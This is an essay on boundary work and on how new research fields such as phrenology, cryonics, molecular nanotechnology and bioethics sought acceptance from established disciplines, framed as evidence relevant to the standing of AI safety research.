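# How New Research Fields Seek Acceptance from Established Disciplines, and What Their Histories Suggest about AI Safety

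## What boundary work is and what acceptance means

Boundary work is the effort to describe science, or a discipline within it, so that some people and activities fall inside and others outside. Mostly, only people inside can hold university posts, win public research money, publish in journals and testify in court as experts. A new research field starts with few of these advantages. Its founders have to persuade members of older disciplines, who control most of the posts and money, that the new questions, methods and people belong in science.

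AI safety, one of the fields now seeking acceptance, is research on preventing harm from AI systems, though many of its researchers use the name mainly for work on catastrophic harm from advanced systems. Its standing is disputed partly because some of its questions concern systems that nobody has built yet, and partly because researchers who study the present harms of AI disagree with its priorities. Computer science, conservation biology and several other fields sought acceptance earlier, and their histories give some evidence about how such attempts can end.

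People make most decisions about who counts as a scientist without using any theory. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) gave everyday examples in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. School administrators put chemistry in the curriculum and leave out alchemy. The National Science Foundation, a US government funder of research, sets standards under which some physicists but no psychics get grants. Journal editors reject some manuscripts as unscientific.

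### The search for a single test

Philosophers have tried since antiquity to say what those administrators and editors should look for, a question they call the demarcation problem. Larry Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, traced it to Aristotle, who held that a science's conclusions must be certain and that it must explain why things happen, whereas a shipbuilder needs to know only how to make a boat float. From Ptolemy's time on, mathematical astronomers built models of planetary motion and compared the predictions with observed positions, but they mostly made no claim about causes, so until the early seventeenth century the prevailing view was that their work was not a science. Galileo and Newton stopped requiring a science to explain causes but still required certainty. By the mid-nineteenth century most thinkers had conceded that any scientific theory might turn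 out wrong, so they gave up that requirement too. Philosophers then appealed to "the scientific method", but could not agree on what it was.

Karl Popper (1963) gave the best-known modern answer in *Science as Falsification*. He recalled that in 1919 his friends who admired Marx, Freud or the Viennese psychologist Alfred Adler saw confirmation of their theories everywhere. When Popper described to Adler a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, Adler explained it at once without having seen the child. Popper noticed that Freud's theory and Adler's could each explain equally well a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight would bend near the sun, so the astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse could have refuted it. Popper concluded that a statement counts as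 scientific only if some conceivable observation would conflict with it, a criterion he called falsifiability.

Laudan objected that Popper's criterion counts far too much as science. The claim that the Earth is flat passes because observation can refute it, and has. Astrologers and Loch Ness monster hunters also pass if they name some observation that would change their minds. The criterion also leaves unclear whether bare claims that something exists, such as "there are atoms", are scientific. In reply to the first objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), Popper held that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters refuse to accept a refutation, as he thought Marxists had done. But this moves the test from the theory to the behaviour of its supporters. That is awkward for Popper, because he complained that Thomas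 Kuhn's rival criterion replaced a rational test with a sociological one.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, had started from behaviour. He described four norms that scientists hold one another to, all in the service of extending what he called certified knowledge:

- Universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the race, nationality or class of the person making it.
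- Communism, in a special sense: findings belong to the whole community, so secrecy breaks the norm.
- Disinterestedness: scientists may be as selfish as anyone else, but their colleagues check results closely enough that cheating seldom pays.
- Organized skepticism: scientists examine even the beliefs that churches or governments treat as beyond question.

Merton knew that scientists break these norms. During the First World War, German, French and English scientists accused one another of dishonesty and incompetence on national grounds. He answered that nationalistic bias is a fault only to someone who already accepts universalism.

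That is a fair defence of the norms as a description of what scientists believe they owe each other, but the norms work badly as a test of what counts as science. Gieryn cited studies that found the supposed marks of science in activities nobody calls science, or found them missing from scientists' daily work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bright and Heesen used Merton's second norm to build a test in 2023, proposing that a claim is scientific to the extent that other researchers can access, use and evaluate it. Their test has the odd result that secretive commercial research is pseudoscience even if its methods are flawless.

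Laudan concluded that the activities people call science share no feature that separates them from non-science. Some scientific theories have passed many tests and others are largely speculation, and many claims in carpentry or football strategy have better support than parts of cosmology. He called demarcation a pseudo-problem and urged philosophers to ask instead whether good evidence supports a particular claim.

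Not everyone goes as far as Laudan. In *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, Maarten Boudry separates the question of how to tell science from pseudoscience, which he thinks is worth asking, from the more territorial question of where science ends and other respectable kinds of inquiry begin. He too sees a growing consensus that no single test will do, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* reports that most specialists now reject Popper's test. Philosophers agree much more that fields such as astrology are pseudoscience than on a general rule for identifying pseudoscience. Nobody can therefore settle a new field's status by checking it against an agreed definition, so its members and opponents have to argue over it.

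### John Tyndall's two descriptions of science

Gieryn studied those arguments, asking how scientists describe science to the public and to governments rather than what science is. He defined boundary work as scientists' "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science" to mark off other activities as non-science. The characteristics can concern science's people, methods, stock of knowledge, values or organisation.

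His main example is John Tyndall (1820–1893), who succeeded Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and gave public lectures there on the progress of science. British scientists then had poor laboratories and few paid posts. Tyndall's friend Thomas Henry Huxley complained in 1874 that no amount of skill in biology was sure to be "convertible into bread and cheese". Tyndall wanted public money and a place for science in education, and two groups stood in the way.

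One was the clergy, who had great influence over schools and universities. In 1874 the Catholic Church in Ireland refused laymen's request to add the physical sciences to its university's curriculum. Clergymen also claimed authority over natural events. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid after national prayers in 1871, they credited the prayers. Tyndall encouraged an experiment that would compare one hospital's death rates before and after the nation prayed for its patients. Nobody ran it, but the proposal caused a furious debate. To distinguish science from religion, Tyndall described science as useful, because it improved the country's material condition, and as empirical, because scientists checked their theories against observed facts. He added that scientists were sceptical and objective while theologians were dogmatic and emotional, and he left poetry and feeling to religion.

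Engineers posed a different problem for Tyndall. Many Britons believed that self-taught men in workshops had produced the steam engine and the telegraph without help from science, which implied there was little reason to pay for science. Tyndall could not counter this by praising science for its facts and usefulness, since engineers had plenty of both, so he described science as theoretical. Brewers, he said in 1876, had learned from long experience "the conditions, not the reasons, of success", and could not explain why a batch went sour. He also described science as pure, because scientists sought knowledge for its own sake while mechanics sought profit. Asked to justify research by its applications, he compared it to Homer's *Iliad*, which nobody values for its practical use.

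Praising the purity of science answered two objections to requests for money. William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that if research led to profitable inventions, industrialists could pay for it themselves. Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the country's elite, were more likely to make room for a form of high culture than for a trade.

Tyndall's rhetoric failed in at least one direct contest. He advised the Board of Trade on lighthouse illumination from 1866 and pressed for more fundamental research, but officials sided with the engineers and he resigned in protest in 1882. Scientists did very well in the longer run, and by 1914 public spending on civil research had reached £2 million, or 3.6 percent of all civil expenditure. Gieryn says only that Tyndall's rhetoric "seems" to have helped, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, because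 much else changed in Britain over those decades.

Tyndall's two accounts of science contradict each other in places, yet Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith. Science is both empirical and theoretical, and both useful and pure. Because of these tensions, scientists can describe their work truthfully in several ways, and their interests guide which description they give to which audience. A reader of any field's account of itself can therefore ask what it leaves out without supposing that its author is lying.

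### Three purposes of boundary work

Gieryn found that people do boundary work for three purposes. The first is to expand their authority into areas another group claims, as Tyndall did. The second is to monopolise authority by expelling rivals who also call themselves scientists, as Edinburgh's anatomists did to the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. The third is to protect their autonomy, which usually means keeping control of their work while others take the blame for its consequences.

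His example of the third purpose comes from the Cold War. In 1982 officials in the Reagan administration feared that American research was helping the Soviet Union arm itself. That August the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due to be presented at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. A panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied the problem in the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The panel agreed that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but found that universities and open publication accounted for very little of it.

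In Gieryn's reading, the panel drew the boundary of science in two different places. Its members argued against controls by placing science in universities and describing its goal as knowledge for its own sake, which made spies, equipment sales and lawbreaking companies responsible for the leaks. But when they argued for generous funding, they reminded legislators that American technology, including military technology, depends on that same university science.

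The reading is persuasive, but Gieryn made the panel sound more absolute than it was. He quoted its recommendation of no restrictions on "any area of university research" and stopped just before the word "unless". The full recommendation covers both basic and applied research, and it has an exception for technology that meets four conditions together:

- it is developing rapidly, with a short path from basic science to application;
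- it has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States is the only source of the information, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Where research met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the panel accepted contracts that barred citizens of certain countries from a project and gave the funding agency 60 days to seek changes to a manuscript, though the university would keep the final right to publish. The panel was protecting scientists' autonomy, as Gieryn thought, but it did so by conceding a small "gray area" to the government to keep control of the rest.

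The bargain largely held. In September 1985 a directive from the White House (1985) cited Corson's study and made it policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Academics were relieved, according to *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, although a closer reading of the directive and its covering memorandum revealed a loophole. Harold Relyea, who wrote a book on such controls, judged that the directive reflected the panel's advice only imperfectly, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

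Non-scientists draw these lines too. *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (Gieryn 1998) includes a chapter on how the US Congress twice separated natural science from social science. Gieryn (1983) noted that researchers can also use the same style of argument within science, to separate one discipline or specialty from another. New fields usually face this kind of argument within science. Their critics are more likely to say that the work is really philosophy, engineering or politics than to call them frauds.

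### How universities certify knowledge

Speeches and reports are the visible part of boundary work, and much of the rest happens in committees. University departments appoint teachers, design degrees and train the doctoral students who will later fill their posts, so a subject without departments has trouble producing new academics. In peer review, journal editors ask other researchers in the subject whether to publish a manuscript. Funding agencies similarly ask panels of experts to judge grant proposals. Universities grant tenure, a permanent post, after a trial period of several years, once senior colleagues and outside specialists have judged the candidate's work, largely by publications and grants.

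Each step depends on the others, and at each step the judges are people an existing discipline has already accepted. This protects science from a good deal of nonsense. Merton thought that pseudo-sciences flourish where qualified colleagues lose control over who may claim expertise. But relying on these judges also puts new fields at a disadvantage, because a new field has few senior members to review its papers and proposals, so they go to specialists in other fields.

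The rules for funding research can change. In July 2026, White House officials told US agencies to experiment with alternatives to peer review, according to the trade publication Higher Ed Dive. The National Science Foundation has begun to pilot one of these, the "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer recommend a proposal that the others do not support. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that golden tickets could rescue risky ideas, and complained that the tenure process rewards small projects over ambitious ones. The administration has also proposed letting political appointees approve awards. The heads of two unions that represent academics replied that scientific expertise and rigorous peer review must guide research priorities. Their reply is boundary work in defence of autonomy, much like the Corson panel's. Golden tickets would probably help unfamiliar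 fields, because a proposal would need to convince only one reviewer. Approval by political appointees could help or ruin such a field, depending on who holds office.

### Four outcomes

In this report, a field is a recognisable community of researchers working on a shared subject, with or without university departments. A discipline is a field that has its own departments, degrees and posts, and the power to judge its members' work. Its members usually also have jurisdiction, an accepted right to be the authority on some class of problems. A new field can gain some of these without the others, so its search for acceptance can end in several ways.

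Absorption means that the new field's questions and people become an ordinary part of an established discipline. The field's members take posts in existing departments and publish in existing journals, and they may eventually no longer need a separate name.

Selective absorption can look like acceptance to outsiders. Members of the established discipline adopt the new field's methods or results, but not its people, name or aims. The founders may find their ideas in the discipline's textbooks and still be unable to get a job in it.

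A separate field has its own lasting venues, posts and funding, and researchers in other fields recognise it. A young researcher must be able to make a career in it without pretending to work on something else, but the field does not need a department in every university.

A marginal field survives, but with little money, few academic jobs and little influence on other disciplines. Its members may keep meeting and publishing for decades, though they write mostly for one another.

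A field can have more than one of these four outcomes at once. One part may enter an established discipline while another stays outside, and funders may welcome researchers whom no department will hire. None of the outcomes settles whether the field's claims are true. Mathematical astronomers predicted the positions of the planets for centuries while the prevailing scholarly view was that their work was not a science.

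## How established disciplines keep newcomers out

Gieryn traced how Edinburgh's anatomists expelled the phrenologists in the early nineteenth century. In the late twentieth century, cryobiologists and chemists shut out two newer groups, often for similar reasons.

### The Edinburgh phrenologists

Franz Joseph Gall, an anatomist and physician, founded phrenology in the late eighteenth century. He held that the brain is the organ of the mind, that each mental faculty has its own organ within it, and that the size of each organ indicates the strength of its faculty. Phrenologists felt for bumps on the skull to judge the size of these organs. An article in the *Edinburgh Review* called the doctrine "trash" in 1803, and the anatomists at Edinburgh's medical school agreed. But Gall's student Johann Spurzheim and Spurzheim's most outspoken recruit, George Combe, kept a popular reputation as genuine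 scientists until at least 1820.

The anatomists' first charge was that Combe had religious and political aims that spoiled his judgement of the evidence. Combe did say that phrenology held the key to all knowledge and supplied the philosophical basis for true Christianity, and phrenologists explained piety by the size of an organ of "veneration". Most scientists of the time wanted peace with the Church, and Gieryn suggests that the anatomists feared a religious backlash against all scientists. Combe replied that science could settle religious and political questions too.

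Critics also said that phrenology was too vague to test. Francis Jeffrey asked why there was an organ for the love of children but none for the love of horses. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science rather than an exact one, which made Hamilton's measurements irrelevant. Hamilton had shown that at least one phrenological claim was testable, so the charge of vagueness fits Combe's reply better than it fits the original claim.

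The third charge was that phrenologists relied on popular opinion instead of expert judgement. Hamilton challenged Combe to produce one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that most experts had already declared their contempt for phrenology and could not judge it fairly, and he compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton. In 1818 he told his audiences to observe nature and decide for themselves. He had a point that the experts were not impartial, but his answer threatened the authority of everyone whose standing depended on their training.

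Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of Logic, and the Edinburgh School of Arts would not let phrenologists use its lecture halls. The Royal Society of Edinburgh, where scientists normally argued such questions, rarely discussed phrenology. The British Association for the Advancement of Science did not let Combe form a phrenological section. He had more success outside science, where he persuaded officials to train prisoners for work that suited the innate capacities supposedly revealed by the bumps on their heads. Meanwhile, in a clear case of selective absorption, physiological psychologists took over some of Gall's ideas without accepting Combe as one of them.

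Gieryn stresses what the anatomists stood to lose. At the university they studied the body's structure and left the mind to moral philosophers, while phrenologists claimed both subjects. But the anatomists were also right that nobody can read character from the skull. Both their interests and the evidence gave them reason to reject phrenology, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to Combe's exclusion.

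### Cryobiologists and cryonics

Cryonics is the preservation of people at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Robert Ettinger brought the idea to the public in a 1964 book, *The Prospect of Immortality*. He imagined "huge surgeon-machines" that would restore frozen brains cell by cell, in a passage quoted in Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*. The nearest established discipline is cryobiology, whose researchers study how cold affects living things and try to preserve cells, embryos and organs.

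*Cold War* (Darwin, 1991) is the fullest account of the conflict, but it is partisan. Mike Darwin, a cryonicist, wrote it as one of the "generals" on his side and warned readers about his prejudices. He quotes letters and minutes for some episodes but relies on private conversations or unnamed informants for others.

By his account, the two groups began on fairly good terms. In July 1968 Arthur Rowe, later one of the harshest critics of cryonics, gave New York cryonicists practical advice by telephone on freezing a patient. Armand Karow took a research grant from the same cryonicists and wrote a column for their newsletter. Five cryobiologists still sat on a cryonics advisory council in March 1969, but within about a year colleagues in the Society for Cryobiology had pressed all of them to resign. Karow told Darwin that his links with cryonics had cost him a place on the editorial board of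 the society's journal.

The pressure later spread beyond the society. Minnesota Valley Engineering made vessels large enough to store a body. An unnamed manager there told Darwin that the society's president, Harold Meryman, had threatened the firm with a boycott unless it stopped supplying cryonicists. The firm complied, and for nearly a decade cryonicists had no reliable commercial supplier. In 1980 another cryobiologist urged California's funeral regulator to investigate cryonics organisations and stop their work. In September 1982 the society adopted a bylaw that let its governors refuse or expel anyone who froze the dead "in anticipation of their reanimation". Members approved it overwhelmingly in a postal ballot.

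A dispute in 1985 is better documented. Cryonicists presented research at the society's annual meeting on deep cooling and blood replacement in dogs, neither of which is cryonics. The board voted ten to none, with one abstention, not to publish the abstracts because, according to its minutes, publication "would be detrimental to the Society". An offer to leave out the names of the cryonics organisations behind the work made no difference. James Southard, the society's vice-president, said on television in 1989 that peer reviewers had found the work was not genuine science, but the minutes do not support this.

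Less than a year after the vote, Peter Mazur, a director of the society, explained the reasons for it in a letter to the society's lawyer. He thought cryonics had no scientific validity. He also disliked the press attention and the fees cryonicists charged, and feared that association with cryonics would damage cryobiologists' careers and drive younger members away. The society was judging people partly by their affiliations. Mazur wrote that the cryonicists who gave it the most trouble were those whose papers were scientifically adequate, because they also published pseudoscience and publicly belonged to "body-freezing organizations".

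Cryonicists at first tried quiet persuasion. When that failed, they threatened to sue over accusations of fraud, and the accusations largely stopped. One group also began building its own storage vessels. Cryonicists challenged cryobiologists in public too. In a 1990 television debate in Melbourne, the embryo specialist Alan Trounson said that ice would form inside the cells of a frozen brain. Darwin replied that slow cooling draws water out of cells before it can freeze there, and his article quotes a review by Mazur that supports him. He seems to have been right about slow cooling, but this does not establish whether anyone could ever repair the other damage from freezing.

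The society removed the ban in December 2017, so cryonicists can now join. Its 2018 position statement, reproduced with Darwin's article, leaves the treatment of dead bodies to personal choice but describes storing them for revival as "an act of speculation or hope, not science". Advocates have since tried other approaches. Biostasis' *Scientists’ Open Letter on Cryonics* lists signatories from universities such as MIT, Harvard and Cambridge. The advocacy group Cryonics Society has praised a writer who presents cryonics as one part of "biostasis", a broader field that includes organ banking and transplant medicine.

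### Chemists and molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which tiny machines, called assemblers, would build products by placing molecules exactly where a design requires them. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, outlined the idea in a journal article in 1981 and brought it to a wide audience in 1986 with his book *Engines of Creation*. In the book he promised vast wealth, much longer lives and the settlement of space, but he also warned that self-copying assemblers might escape control and consume the Earth's resources. That year he and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute, which spread his ideas through newsletters, conferences and prizes.

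*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011), a study based on interviews, newsletters, press coverage and congressional hearings, found that most scientists who heard of these ideas thought they were science fiction. But many of them found the word "nanotechnology" useful. As early as 1987, Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered funds for nanotechnology, which it defined as manufacture and measurement at scales between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A good deal of ordinary chemistry and physics met that definition without involving assemblers.

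The chemist Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon, became the leading advocate of this broader nanotechnology. He had read Drexler's book in 1991 and later said it started his interest in the subject, and he spoke at Foresight conferences in 1995 and 1997. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that medical research budgets were growing fast at the time while those for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated, and that nanotechnology could get Congress excited about the physical sciences. A physicist admitted that researchers who wanted the money had hyped the subject "way beyond Drexler". President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multibillion-dollar research programme, in January 2000.

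Most of the money went to chemistry and materials science. This was an odd form of selective absorption, because scientists took the newcomers' name and much of their excitement but not their central method. Peterson had complained in 1998 of "wannabes looking for funding" and expected that her group would have to keep inventing new terms for its goals. Drexler began to call his goal "molecular manufacturing".

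Drexler's warnings then became a problem for the scientists who had adopted the word "nanotechnology". A magazine essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000 and a Michael Crichton novel in 2002 spread fears about the technology, and Smalley believed they threatened public support. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were physically impossible. An assembler would need many "fingers" to control the atoms in a reaction, he wrote, and these would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

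*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters between the two men, published in a chemists' magazine. Drexler wrote that Smalley was attacking a straw man. Drexler's assemblers would position whole reactive molecules and, like enzymes, would need no fingers to hold single atoms. Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water, so an assembler that used them could never make steel or a silicon crystal. If Drexler had some other chemistry in mind, Smalley wrote, he should describe it.

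Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He cited his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, for the supporting analysis and asked for an independent scientific review. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but seldom the one you want, and that the reactions that would work reliably probably made up "a very, very short list". He ended by describing Houston schoolchildren who feared self-replicating robots. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he called on other chemists to join him in reassuring the children.

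Smalley's chemical objection was serious, and Drexler had theory but no working device to answer it with. The closing appeal had no bearing on whether assemblers can work, but it makes more sense if the debate was also about whose research counts as nanotechnology. Kaplan and Radin (2011) argue in *Bounding an emerging technology* that people who debate nanotechnology are also deciding this, with consequences for funding and legislation.

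An earlier version of Congress's 2003 nanotechnology bill ordered a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing, but the final text limited the study to "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to Drexler, reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes the group's president, Mark Modzelewski, as saying that the "legitimate scientific community" had no interest in Drexler's "sci-fi notions". The 2003 law put federal nanotechnology spending on course to pass $1 billion a year by 2008. By 2005 the Foresight Institute had rewritten its mission around the benefits of nanotechnology in general and said less about self-replicating machines.

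### Exclusion or weak claims?

Luke Muehlhauser compared the two modern cases for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted lessons for the young field of research on risks from advanced AI. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, found three patterns in both:

- advocates sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work, which irritated scientists who thought their own work deserved the attention;
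- advocates spoke dismissively of the neighbouring discipline, from which they could most naturally have recruited researchers;
- members of that discipline, perhaps largely in response, organised to keep the advocates out.

Muehlhauser suggests these patterns slowed both fields, but he is "very uncertain" whether they made much difference. He says doubts about feasibility might fully explain the slow growth. He also warns that his examples of exclusion in cryonics come from Darwin, who may be biased.

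The order of events supports only part of this account. Ettinger's popular book came before any serious technical programme in cryonics, but several cryobiologists were still friendly four or five years after it appeared. Darwin says that cryonicists criticised cryobiologists only mildly until the mid-1970s, well after the pressure on advisers began. If he is right, the cryonicists' dismissive talk was more a result of exclusion than a cause, though Darwin, as a cryonicist, has a reason to remember it that way. Drexler published a technical article five years before his popular book, but did not publish his full technical case until 1992.

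Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology may instead have stalled because their central claims were weak. Nobody knew how to revive a frozen mammal, and even *The case for cryonics* (Moen, 2015) defends only a small but "non-negligible" chance that cryonics is technically feasible. Exclusion alone does not easily explain the fate of molecular nanotechnology either. Smalley, a chemist with ample resources, admired Drexler's book and attended the field's conferences, yet concluded that assemblers would not work.

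Darwin objected that governments pay for plenty of speculative science. By his count, they had spent $20 billion on fusion power over forty years without learning whether it would ever be practical. The comparison is fair up to a point, but Darwin himself noticed that fusion research requires nothing from people except funding, while cryonicists ask dying people to act now. A field of doubtful feasibility could provoke more hostility if it also charges clients.

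Weak claims probably explain most of the slow growth in both fields. But they do not explain why the Society for Cryobiology refused to print dog research unrelated to cryonics, or why an industry group lobbied against a study that might have proved the group right. Such exclusion also makes it harder to tell whether weak claims or exclusion slowed a field's growth, because it discourages the people most likely to test the claims. Darwin reports that in 1981 a supervisor threatened to fire a leading organ researcher for his private ties to cryonics.

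Experiments that test part of a claim, and that both sides accept in advance, would provide better evidence. Cryobiologists could check how much of a brain's fine structure survives current preservation methods, and chemists could count how many of Drexler's proposed reactions work reliably when a machine positions the molecules. If well-funded attempts kept failing, that would suggest the fields were rejected because their claims were weak. If they succeeded and journals and universities still turned the researchers away, exclusion would be the better explanation. Darwin predicted in 1991 that even successfully preserving a kidney, liver or heart would not change cryobiologists' minds.

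## How new fields recruit people, money and authority

Weak claims can hold a field back, but it may need more than sound ones to grow. The sociologist Scott Frickel thinks people are mostly wrong to believe that the best new ideas drive science. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, he argued that ideas succeed when their supporters build networks and alliances strong enough to overturn an orthodoxy or defeat challengers. He said new ideas are necessary but not enough to explain the outcome.

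### Four conditions for a successful movement

Frickel had developed this view with another sociologist, Neil Gross, in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), which tries to explain when such movements emerge, gain prestige and become stable. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme or project "in the face of resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community". Researchers who extend accepted work without meeting resistance are therefore not a movement. Frickel and Gross call these movements political because their success would redistribute posts, money and attention. They modelled the theory on studies of social movements, although scholars who join an intellectual movement usually face smaller risks, mainly to their reputations.

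The theory has four propositions, all of which hold only if other things are equal. One is that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main direction of their field. Breaking with colleagues can damage a career, and Frickel and Gross doubt that people take that risk for prestige alone, so they look for a real grievance. Senior scholars are in the best position to act on one because they have more freedom and resources. Newcomers can also bring grievances. Women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s, for example, found that the accepted wisdom did not fit their experience. The proposition would be less plausible if movements began just as often among obscure scholars, or if eminent scholars with similar complaints usually started nothing.

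Movements are also more likely to succeed when they have access to key resources. Their members organise on top of their usual teaching, publishing and grant applications, so they need money and journals that will print their work. A shortage of academic jobs can help a movement at first, because it breeds dissent, but members eventually need secure posts. Finding that well-funded movements do no better than poor ones with equally promising ideas would count against the claim about resources. A test would have to measure resources early, since success also attracts money.

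The third condition is access to places where members can spend time with potential recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and, above all, departments with graduate students. A supporter who runs a laboratory can influence its students for years. The Society for Cryobiology closed one such place to cryonicists when it barred them. Personal contact would matter less than Frickel and Gross think if movements that spread through books and press coverage recruited researchers just as well.

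Finally, members of a movement have to frame their ideas in ways that resonate with the concerns of the scholars they want to win over. Scholars like their work to fit their idea of what kind of thinker they are. Members therefore explain what the movement stands for, tell a story about its founders and say how it differs from its rivals. Tyndall did something similar when he described science differently to different audiences. This proposition is the hardest to test because it is true by definition if "resonate" means only that people joined. To test it fairly, researchers would have to ask scholars what they thought of the framing before anyone knew whether the movement would succeed.

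Frickel and Gross claim only that certain conditions make an outcome more likely, so no single case can refute their propositions. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, an article about the theory on the blog Understanding Society, objects to the name "general theory" and prefers to call it a set of generalisations about helpful conditions, with little detail on how particular institutions and networks changed particular fields. That seems right, and the propositions are more useful for deciding what to look for in a field's history than for predicting its future. They also don't cover whether a movement's ideas are true, because Frickel and Gross treat the acceptance of an idea as a social process. We therefore can't use their theory to judge whether chemists rejected assemblers for good reasons.

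Not every new field tries to overturn an old one. *New Academic Fields as Admittance-Seeking Social Movements* (2008) uses the case of strategic management, a subject taught in business schools, to model a new field as a group seeking admission. Such a group might do better to reassure established scholars than to attack them.

### Taking over a neglected problem

Frickel and Gross mainly studied how supporters of an idea mobilise. The sociologist Andrew Abbott studied how one group takes a class of problems from another. In his 1988 book *The System of Professions*, he described professions as competing for jurisdiction. New technology or social change can weaken a profession's hold on its problems, or create problems that nobody yet controls.

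Abbott thought that a profession needs abstract knowledge to compete. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *The professions as an object of study* (2008), he wrote that beauticians can get licences and estate agents can write codes of ethics, but only a group with abstract knowledge can redefine its problems and "seize new problems". Doctors did this when they came to treat alcoholism and children's hyperactivity as medical conditions. Psychotherapists took over problems that people used to bring to the clergy, but competition can also end in a negotiated division of the work, as it did between lawyers and accountants.

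A group can also lose a problem to another group by ignoring it. *The system of professions*, a review of Abbott's book of the same name, gives the example of user experience design, the work of making software easy and pleasant to use. Computer scientists ignored it, and some schools of library and information science now teach it. The reviewer also sees a serious limitation in Abbott's theory, which has so many interacting variables that it can show where a contest is likely but not who will win.

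A new field may find it easier to start with a neglected problem than with one that established disciplines are already working on. Its founders still need money, recruits, a persuasive way to describe their work, and someone with power who accepts them as the experts. American bioethicists got all of these within about fifteen years.

### How American doctors lost control of medical ethics

Bioethics is the study of ethical questions raised by medicine and biology. Before the 1960s, doctors in the United States wrote the codes and most of the books on medical ethics, and few people questioned their right to. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argues that the American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' organisation, gave this authority away. From 1903 until the 1970s, it left individual doctors to interpret its principles by their own moral sense.

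That became a problem when surgeons began to transplant hearts and hospitals had to decide which patients would get scarce kidney dialysis machines. In 1972 the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. In Muehlhauser's reading, most of the medical profession saw the ethical questions as a distraction from treating patients. Theologians and philosophers began to work on them full time instead.

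Foundations paid for much of the early work in bioethics. In 1969 Daniel Callahan, a philosopher, and Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist, founded the Hastings Center with money from the Rockefeller Foundation and others. It hired researchers, ran workshops, invited visiting scholars and published what became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation gave $1.35 million to establish the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University in 1971, and within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimates that private foundations and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without the philanthropists, though he admits it is hard to know.

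Bioethicists got their official authority from the government, and doctors and scientists unintentionally helped them get it. In the late 1960s Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on whether the government needed a formal way to deal with new biological technologies. According to *What's the Use?*, a comparison of federal bioethics commissions, the heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard and the biochemist Arthur Kornberg told Congress that moralizers would use a commission to obstruct science. Other witnesses implied that they had better things to do than testify, and that outsiders were not competent to judge. *Bioethics as a Governance Practice* draws on the historian David Rothman to argue that this resistance frustrated politicians and helped persuade them to create commissions on which doctors were a minority. Bioethicists therefore gained authority partly because doctors had neglected the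 subject and partly because doctors refused to share it.

After Tuskegee, Congress created a national commission to protect people who take part in research. The law allowed at most five of the commission's 11 members to be scientists or doctors (Chadwick and Wilson, 2018, *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK*). In 1978 the commission issued the Belmont Report, which set out three principles for researchers to follow, namely respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Its main author, Tom Beauchamp, was a philosopher at the Kennedy Institute, so a foundation had helped to support the person who wrote the government's principles.

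Bioethicists also took over teaching. Of the 102 American medical schools surveyed about medical ethics in 1972, 94 replied. None of these required a course in it, and 15 said they didn't teach it at all. By 1984, 84 percent of American medical schools had made such a course compulsory in the first two years. Publishers had seen no market for textbooks while the subject was optional. Instructors therefore turned to *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which Beauchamp and the theologian James Childress had published in 1979, and new doctors learned to discuss ethics in the bioethicists' terms.

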